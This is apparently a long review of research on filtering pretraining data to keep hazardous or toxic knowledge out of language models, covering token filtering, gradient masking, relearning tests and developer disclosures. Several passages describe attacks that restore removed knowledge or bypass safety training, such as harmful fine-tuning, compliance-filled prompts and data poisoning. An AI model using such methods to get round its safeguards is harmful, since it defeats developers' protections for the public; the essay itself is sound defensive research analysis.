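The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* discarded whole documents, and around half of those it flagged had nothing to do with biological threats. Filtering smaller pieces of text should discard less harmless text. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to prevent them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability, but they can learn enough medicine for tests to detect when it is missing.

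The researchers based their definition of medicine on the exams they used for testing. The definition covers symptoms, treatments, virology, neurology and human physiology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare.

### Medicine in small doses

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens. In another 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a smaller share of medical tokens, like an article on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in one sentence.

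A document filter has to keep or discard each of these pages whole. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. It therefore discarded about as much non-medical text as medical text, and left the scattered medical sentences in the other 82%. A model can learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that contained an occasional French phrase.

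To filter tokens, the researchers needed a label for each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation, so that it covered a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. They trained a classifier that needs much less compute on these labels and ran it over the corpus. The classifier reads in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers.

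In a comparison at 521 million parameters, the filtered share of the text ranged from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to a model's predictions of medical text, token filtering did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

### Masking a word or replacing it

Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch." Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering such words.

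With loss masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but its predictions for the three marked words don't count toward the training loss. With replacement, those predictions don't count either, and a special "hidden" token replaces each marked word. Rathi and Radford call the second method "removal", meaning removal from the text.

Masking still lets the model learn about medical words indirectly. When the model predicts "before lunch", "catheter" is already in its context, and training can adjust how the model represents that word if the change helps predict the words that follow. Over many documents, the model could learn a fair amount about how medical words relate to ordinary ones without ever being rewarded for producing a medical word. Replacement prevents this, but the model then has to make its other predictions from sentences with the medical words missing.

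Unlike Korbak and colleagues' control tokens, the hidden token stands in for text instead of labelling it.

### Compute slowdown

A rise in medical loss from, say, 2.9 to 3.6 is hard to interpret by itself. Rathi and Radford convert it into computing power:

compute slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

C(filtered) is the computing power that went into the filtered model. C(unfiltered) is the amount that would bring a model trained on unfiltered text to the same medical loss. Suppose that unfiltered models follow this pattern, with made-up numbers:

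| Units of computing power | Medical loss without filtering |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |

A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a medical loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100. If the filtered model's loss were 3.42, the matching point would lie between two rows, at about 31 units, and the slowdown would be a little over 30.

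For the real 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token replacement. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the computing power used for training grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The token-replacement model did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

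That is well below 61 million, the bottom of the range the researchers describe. Unless they also measured a smaller unfiltered model, they must have reached the 7,000-fold slowdown by extending the baseline curve past its last point. Within the range, the result would only support a slowdown of more than about 900-fold. That is still very large, but the 7,000 figure deserves less weight than the paper's abstract gives it.

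#### Why the slowdown grows

Both kinds of filtering produced larger slowdowns in larger models. If medical loss falls as C^(−a) without filtering and as C^(−b) with it, and b is smaller than a, then setting the two losses equal gives:

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

For example, if b is half of a, 100 times as much computing power makes the slowdown 10 times as large. The filtered models still get better at medicine as they grow, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

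Roland and colleagues also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, even before any fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

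In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining.

#### A loss can be high for a shallow reason

Token filtering has an unfair advantage on this measure because it never trains the model to output medical words. When "catheter" is the correct next word, it adds 20.7 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, but only 9.2 if the probability is one in 10,000. A model could make that improvement just by learning that medical words appear in medical papers, without learning what a catheter is for.

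Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they deleted part of a network to remove its Spanish. Before comparing losses, they fitted a simple correction to the output scores so that extremely low probabilities for the relevant words wouldn't make the removal look more thorough than it was. Rathi and Radford describe no such correction, but they acknowledge that the loss favours masking, which is one reason they also tested their largest models with questions.

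### Exams and invented answers

The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them about reading and everyday reasoning, to teach them the format. They then tested the models on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and the other from the US licensing exam. All the filtered models scored around chance. Their scores did not drop noticeably in science and technology outside biology and medicine, or in other subjects, but token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

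Exam scores have a floor, though. A document-filtered model with a slowdown of 30 and a token-filtered model with a slowdown in the thousands both scored near it, so these scores are a poor measure of how much more token filtering removed.

The methods differ more clearly on open-ended questions. The researchers trained the models to chat, then asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Another language model judged the answers. Token filtering reduced correct answers much more than document filtering did, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. Correct answers were 10 times rarer according to the text and up to 20 times rarer according to a caption.

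The sample answers are more informative than either number. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, the unfiltered model named the right bacterium and contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong microbes. The model trained with masked tokens attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with replaced tokens described a problem with cell division. All three filtered models treated a question about telling a cold from Covid as partly about temperature, and the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs below 40°F.

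Judging by these answers, the filtered models seem to lack medical knowledge rather than suppress it. They still write fluent English, and they use whatever non-medical meanings of the words they have learned. But a model trained to garble its answers might produce similar text, so the recovery test still matters.

### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on research papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it could predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model could. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forbidden subject, to unfiltered models.

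Before the attack, the unlearned model had by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the model with replaced tokens. Most of this difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to reach baseline performance, the model with masked tokens needed 3 times as many, and the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many.

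How strongly this result suggests suppression depends on which model the unlearned model is compared with. The unlearned model needed 0.67 times as much as the document-filtered model, which would put it nearer to removal, but only 0.08 times as much as the model with replaced tokens, which points firmly to suppression. The unlearned model and the attack are the same in both comparisons. The document-filtered model is a poor substitute for one that never trained on medical text, because it trained on all the medical sentences in the pages its filter kept. A study that compares unlearning only with document filtering can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

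Glarou and Jaggi also tried token replacement in their medical experiment. At about one billion parameters, recovery took 230,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 after document filtering. Token filtering was again harder to undo, but only by a factor of about 2.2, compared with nearly 9 based on Rathi and Radford's figures for their larger model. The results don't conflict outright, because the two teams used different model sizes and filter strengths, but Glarou and Jaggi's result is a reason not to count on a factor near 9.

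#### Recovery in larger models

Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, regardless of treatment. This ratio fell fastest for the unlearned models, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the text needed for recovery fell as a share of pretraining text largely because larger models were pretrained on more text. The falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that filtering gets easier to undo in larger models. Pretraining text grew about ninefold between the smallest model and the largest, while the amount needed for recovery changed much less. It went from 130,000 tokens to 100,000 after document filtering, and from 160,000 to 230,000 after token filtering, though the largest model also had a somewhat heavier filter. Maiwald and colleagues gave all their protein models the same amount of pretraining,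 and the share needed for recovery rose with size.

#### Sixteen papers or 305 million tokens

Glarou and Jaggi point out that these amounts are small. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers and 230,000 is about 37. Yet the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 305 million tokens.

The most likely explanation is that the two attacks measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, and a model can't learn the facts of virology from 16 papers. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. Their models had trained on web pages, so they could learn a lot about how research papers are written from just a few of them. The unfiltered model wasn't fine-tuned on those papers, which makes its score easier to match. A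 fairer test would fine-tune both models on the same papers before comparing them.

Shilov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They kept biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the fine-tuning text was presumably similar in style to the pretraining text. Recovery took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how many neighbouring subjects the filter also removed. Filtering again beat unlearning, by a factor of about seven. These amounts are hundreds of times larger than in the medical experiment, although the models also differ in other ways.

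I would trust the ranking of the methods, which has held across teams and subjects, but put little weight on the token counts. Rathi and Radford's experiment doesn't show that an attacker would need a large collection of texts, and Glarou and Jaggi's doesn't show that 16 papers would restore a filtered model's medical knowledge.

Roland and colleagues combine the two kinds of measurement. They first fine-tune every model on the same small sample of the withheld subject, about half a million tokens, then work out how much computing power a model trained without filtering would have needed to reach the same loss. As a result, the measured effect of filtering mostly excludes gaps in knowledge that a few hundred examples can fill.

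### Recognising medicine without knowing it

Rathi and Radford also fitted linear probes to the models' activations to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes did almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one. They did worse on small models with token filtering, but the gap closed as the models grew.

A second probe makes it hard to argue that the medical knowledge was still in the model, as the first probe alone might suggest. In this test, which used models with 61 million parameters, probes on the token-filtered models were substantially worse than probes on the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. All the models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text. The document-filtered model did not show the same weakness, presumably because some text on both subjects got through its filter.

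Rathi and Radford suggest that a probe can score well at detecting medical text by separating the words the model was trained on from those that were filtered out, since the filtered words are medical. Pretraining has shaped how the model represents the first group and has done little for the second, and the probe can pick up that difference. Similarly, someone who can't read Finnish can still sort Finnish pages from English ones, but can't sort the Finnish pages by subject.

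A topic probe can therefore succeed because the model lacks the knowledge, so its success isn't evidence of suppression, and making it fail wouldn't help a developer show removal. The subfield probe is better because it requires distinctions within medicine, but it still doesn't directly test knowledge of medical facts. A model might use a few common words to tell neurology from infectious disease while knowing nothing about how to treat either. The subfield result also comes only from the smallest models. Since the gap on the topic probe shrank with model size, the subfield probe would be worth repeating at 1.8 billion parameters.

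### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

If a model says that peer pressure causes botulism, its answer won't help a poisoner, but it isn't much use to anyone else either, so a developer would rather the model declined the question. There was some reason to think that filtering would make it harder for a model to decline, because it may need to know a subject to recognise questions about it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with replaced tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with masked tokens refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

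As with the probes, the researchers explain that the model only has to separate text like its training data from text unlike it to refuse correctly, and replacing the medical tokens makes the two easy to tell apart. I infer that document filtering makes this harder because the model has still seen many medical words in the remaining pages, but the researchers don't say why document filtering did so poorly. When they trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model was only slightly behind, so its poor performance may be partly due to the refusal format.

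They don't expect the same for toxicity, because a model has seen all the words in harmless settings, so unfamiliarity can't be the signal.

If someone trained these refusals away, the model would still give wrong answers about botulism. But the method is coarse, because a developer can't easily teach a token-filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease and attempt those about neurology if it can't tell the two apart.

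### How far medicine can stand in for a dangerous subject

Medicine is a convenient subject to filter because it has a large specialized vocabulary, plenty of public exams, and hundreds of features in an existing autoencoder. A narrow hazardous topic might have few such features. Rathi and Radford note that the labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, an advantage that a company building the most capable model of its day won't have.

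The classifier screens for medical knowledge, while the goal is to remove medical capability. The two mostly overlap, but some text may make a model better at medicine without being about medicine, and this kind of filter would miss it.

The greatest uncertainty is whether filtering will work as well on larger models. The trend up to 1.8 billion parameters favours filtering, but Rathi and Radford worry that it could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful of documents that a search tool puts in its prompt. They call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters and advise against relying on filtering alone. Even if the trend reverses, they expect filtering to remain somewhat useful, because a model that has to work out a dangerous subject step by step produces more written reasoning for a monitor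 to catch.

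## When harmful text gets past the filter

A filter withholds only the text that its classifier finds. If a corpus contains a billion tokens about a dangerous subject and the filter catches 99% of them, the model still trains on 10 million. With ten times as much text and the same filter, it trains on 100 million. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in the training data, showing that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. The parallel is loose, because attackers write their documents to influence the model, unlike virologists whose papers get past a filter.

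Developers also have to decide what counts as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities, but notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context and that the many languages on the internet make classification harder.

### Choosing a filter for weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that compared six methods of detecting harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute searched for names from a list. Another used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The most accurate prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a written description of the forbidden content.

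The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For harmful documents, they had a version of Sonnet without refusals answer questions from WMDP, the family of tests that includes WMDP-Bio. For harmless ones, Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. On these documents, Sonnet achieved an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and 1 is perfect.)

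Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Accuracy on generated documents was a poor guide to how well a filter worked in pretraining. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that a written description doesn't capture harm as well as labelled examples do.

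They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it was harmful. This checks for false alarms, but it can't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

### A third of the margin above chance

Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). It did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, code or prose.

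The researchers report this as a 33% reduction, measured relative to guessing, which scores 25%:

- Without filtering, the model scored 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- With filtering, it scored 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
- Filtering therefore removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points, or 33%.

Subtracting chance makes sense because a model with no relevant knowledge would still score 25%. Without the subtraction, the reduction would be only 9%. But the 33% figure depends on small differences between scores, and if the margins are standard errors, it is uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way.

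Two thirds of the margin above chance remained after filtering. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* left 54% of it on WMDP-Bio, though with a different model and a narrower set of questions. The remaining 5.8 points could come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, from general science or from clues in the answer options. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below 46% on Anthropic's own questions, and a model can get 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest option. The unfiltered model had apparently learned little about weapons, so this was a weak test of removal.

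Chen and colleagues report no test of how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or prompting could restore, and leave that to future work. The lost 2.9 points probably reflect missing knowledge, since leaving documents out doesn't train a model to suppress knowledge it has, but the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could put that knowledge back.

### Weights set aside for deletion

Shilov and colleagues designed their method, selective gradient masking, for labels that miss some of the harmful text. It is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud and co-authors introduced in 2024 and which also underlies Roland and colleagues' GRAM. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the harmful subject before training begins. In a 64-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. Training then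 depends on the label:

- Text labelled harmful passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the general weights learn to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

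When the classifier misses harmful text, the model trains on it as usual, and nothing forces the model to store what it learns in the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues still expect much of it to end up there, an effect called absorption. Suppose the harmful subject is Spanish, and training on labelled Spanish text has already adjusted the reserved neurons to help predict it. When the model trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, those neurons contribute to the predictions, so training adjusts them further and makes them more useful for the next Spanish story. Training probably also changes the general weights less, because the reserved neurons have already corrected some of the errors.

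To look for this effect, the researchers took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it English and Spanish text without masking, and measured how strongly each would change the reserved and general weights. Spanish had a much larger effect on the reserved weights than English did. But it affected the general weights almost as much as English did, which is surprising given how little Spanish those weights seem to learn. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but the evidence that absorption happens is still stronger than the explanation of how it works.

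### Spanish stories without labels

Shilov and colleagues trained the 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then compared their method with a filter that missed the same stories.

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, 144 million tokens of it went through ordinary training. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these two amounts leakage:

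965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though this is a very small range from which to predict how large models would behave.

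Masking reduces general ability somewhat. When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as one trained with a perfect filter, but it predicted English only about as well as the model with the imperfect filter did 80% of the way through training. Masking has no advantage over filtering when the classifier finds everything. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish.

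The researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as slang or a language it handles badly. If the missed text differs enough from the labelled text, it may not activate the reserved neurons, and absorption could be weaker. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it concerns behaviour learned through rewards rather than knowledge from pretraining.

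### Biology in Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article only one label, so the labels had natural errors. An article labelled as medicine, for example, might also contain a good deal of biology.

The researchers compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows what share of its full training compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the masked and filtered models do.

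| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models score above 100% on general subjects because they trained on more general text in the time that filtering freed. Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because the smallest ordinary model in the comparison used about 2% of the full run's computing power. Masking also gave a better trade-off than filtering when the researchers removed military subjects instead.

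They then fine-tuned the biology models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology text as well as an untreated model did. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, as many as the strict-filter model and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU.

Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens in total. Restoring the masked model's biology knowledge took about two thirds as much text, compared with a tenth for RMU. This suggests that masking removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it, even though the model's pretraining data included all the biology articles.

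The masked model was slightly worse on general subjects, which might also have slowed its recovery, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, when their general ability was about the same as the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weak-filter model. But its performance on biology improved faster at first, so the researchers infer that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

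These results measure how well small models predict text, and the models were too weak to get a useful score on WMDP. Biology also made up almost 4% of the corpus, probably far more than a weapons-related subject would. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could still supply the missing information in the prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage over filtering when they removed the labels from half of all their training data. Their filter treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM let all its modules learn from it. Deleting a module then removed much more knowledge of the sensitive subject than filtering had. Roland and colleagues leave label errors that aren't random to future work. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model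 and isn't sure it ever will. Anthropic adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### What developers disclose about their own filters

Rathi and Radford write that most leading companies use basic data filtering for safety, but the companies publish little about it. In August 2025, Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that companies could filter as thoroughly as *Deep Ignorance* had, "and who knows if they do it".

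The most informative disclosure is about gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released that month. In the model card, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had used for GPT-4o. In its study of the model's worst-case risks, OpenAI also says it cut several biology datasets by about half.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. After training both models not to refuse, it found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. The cut apparently made no substantial difference, which is unsurprising if the remaining documents repeated most of the same facts. The result is weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous text, because OpenAI designed the comparison to test the effect of halving the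 datasets and the two models may differ in many other ways.

OpenAI suggests that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, but it did not test this. It tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology using reinforcement learning with web browsing, and there was no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. OpenAI could therefore estimate how dangerous the model could become, but not how much of that ability filtering had removed.

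More recent documents are vaguer. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI states without giving figures that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text as "filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules and classifiers among the measures that "may" be used to remove illegal content, but doesn't mention weapons knowledge, which can be hazardous without being illegal, as in a virology paper.

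Anthropic's (2026) reports on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are similarly brief about filtering, mentioning methods "including deduplication and classification". The same reports give a better indication of what any filtering achieved, because Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore relies on safeguards such as automated filters that block dangerous requests, and does not argue that the models lack the capability.

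Such safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open-weight models, describes filtering out personal and other sensitive data to protect privacy rather than to remove weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the company Reflection. It reports filtering out explicit content and personal data, and leaves detectors for specific harms to future work.

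European law has produced more documents but not much more detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, not to show what a model can't do. AIAL, an Irish research group, graded 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It criticised wording such as "may use" in descriptions of how companies filter illegal content, because readers can't tell whether a company did any filtering.

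None of these disclosures lets an outsider judge whether filtering removed a capability. Outsiders would need an estimate of how much hazardous text the filter missed, and a recovery test that compares the model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Anthropic's 2025 experiment had such a pair of models, but outsiders can't fine-tune them. They can fine-tune gpt-oss but have no unfiltered version to compare it with. They could still train it on some facts about a hazardous subject and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first, as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models. If the model recalled the other facts, the filter had not kept them out. Failing to recall them wouldn't show that the filter worked, because the model might never have learned them even without a filter.

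## Filtering toxic text: knowledge compared with tendencies

Developers filter web text for insults, threats and slurs in much the same way as they filter it for weapons knowledge, but the results have been very different. After O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology texts, 305 million tokens of fine-tuning did not fully restore their models' knowledge of biology. Filtering out toxic text has done much less to change how models behave, and in some experiments it has made them behave worse.

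### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer might be better off with some toxic text in the corpus. (A different team, whose first author is also called Li, wrote *Beyond Safe Data*.) They reasoned that if later training only bypasses the mechanism behind a model's toxic habits, it might help if the model represented toxicity more distinctly, so that developers could steer it away more precisely.

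The argument depends on how networks store concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a line with one of them. Three features in a plane can at best lie 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them were 10 degrees apart, both would have an entanglement of 0.98, and pushing the activations along one direction would move them almost as far along the other. So if a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity might lie close to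 that of something common and harmless, and steering the model away from toxicity would also damage the harmless feature.

In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, the researchers made some features rare in the training data. As they added more examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features dropped sharply and approached the average for the others, about 0.8.

They then pretrained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text constant. To look for a representation of toxicity, they fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a small component of the network, and tested whether the probe could distinguish toxic statements from harmless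 ones. The average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. But more heads in the 25% model reached a high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

Only the toy experiment directly measured entanglement, which is how much a feature overlaps with other features. The probes measured how well an attention head separates toxic from harmless text, which is a different property.

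#### More toxic at first, easier to correct

The table compares a model trained without 4chan text to one trained with 10% 4chan text. Perspective API, an automatic rating service, rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of prompts from the Toxigen collection on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering here means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

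| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment the model scored lower for toxicity than the clean model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. With preference training, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% and higher at 20%. Li and colleagues treat 10% as the best share for their small models and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

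The entanglement explanation only partly fits these results. Steering at a given strength should do less collateral damage in the model with the more distinct representation, but strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text more in the 10% model (from 2.62 to 3.23) than in the clean one (from 2.60 to 2.88). The 10% model still has the better trade-off, because weak steering makes it less toxic than strong steering makes the clean model, and raises its loss to only 2.65.

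Li and colleagues also tried two ways of labelling pretraining text by its toxicity, both similar to Korbak and colleagues' conditional training. When prompted with the non-toxic label, the resulting models scored 22.0 and 19.0 on Toxigen, about half the clean model's score. On a second set of prompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the clean model's 31.2. The 10% model with weak steering did better on both sets, scoring 16.3 and 20.1 respectively.

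Cleaning the corpus lowered the model's toxicity but came nowhere near removing its ability to produce toxic text. The strongest evidence in the table is the 41.4 in the top left corner. That model had trained on no 4chan text, only on a corpus cleaned of most toxic content, and it still continued the prompts in a fairly toxic way. An automated search for adversarial prompts also drew harmful replies from it in 80% of cases, compared with 82% for the 10% model.

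Adding toxic text to pretraining doesn't make a model incapable of producing it either. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, as with SafeBeam, and the 10% model is then the more toxic of the two. Preference training changes the weights, but Li and colleagues measured only how far it lowered toxicity, not how much fine-tuning it would take to restore it. Their method therefore makes most sense for a company that keeps its weights private.

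### Keeping only the safest text

Maini and colleagues ran into a similar problem with requests for harmful help. Their series of models started with the safest text and added the other materials one at a time. After safety training and fine-tuning on maths, attacks succeeded at these rates:

- raw web text: 38.8%;
- only text with a harmfulness score of 0, the safest: 43.8%;
- with rewritten versions of text that had scored 1 to 3: 33.6%;
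- with refusals based on text that had scored 4 or 5: 25.1%;
- with moral lessons: 20.0%.

(Their published figures for the last model disagree. The 23.0% quoted earlier for the same combination of data is also theirs.)

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never encountered unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. In their figures, the rewritten text reduced compliance the most, by 10.2 points, followed by the refusals at 8.5 and the moral lessons at 5.1, although they call the lessons the largest gain.

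The additions lowered the attack success rate by about 24 points, while filtering raised it by five. Each mixture has only one figure, so it's hard to tell how much of the five-point rise would recur in a second set of pretraining runs. The safest text is also a narrower corpus, and Maini and colleagues warn that training on it alone risks losing factual coverage. So the series is good evidence that filtering didn't help, but weaker evidence that it hurt. Sam and colleagues later found that a base model trained only on safe text completed the most harmful prompts, which also suggests that filtering hurt, but this finding comes from largely the same group using the same kind of data.

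### Attacks on a filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-trained models because these results seemed to contradict their own. One model was a baseline, and the other had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The attacks included fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and prompts filled with examples of compliance. The researchers then gave the models 250 new harmful requests, and another language model graded whether each reply complied and how good its help was.

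The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the baseline, and prompts filled with examples worked substantially better on it. Both models were fairly resistant to an automated search for hostile prompts and to direct changes to their activations. The circuit-breaking safeguard was effective here, although benign fine-tuning had quickly disabled it in the biology experiments.

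The researchers published these results as a graph, so the size of each effect is uncertain, and they warn that much larger models may behave differently. The fine-tuning attack was also bound to narrow any gap between the models, because it trained them to comply using thousands of examples, and even a model that had never seen a harmful request could learn to comply from far fewer. The result with example-filled prompts is harder to dismiss, because both models saw the same examples and the filtered one followed them more readily.

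### Precise facts and general tendencies

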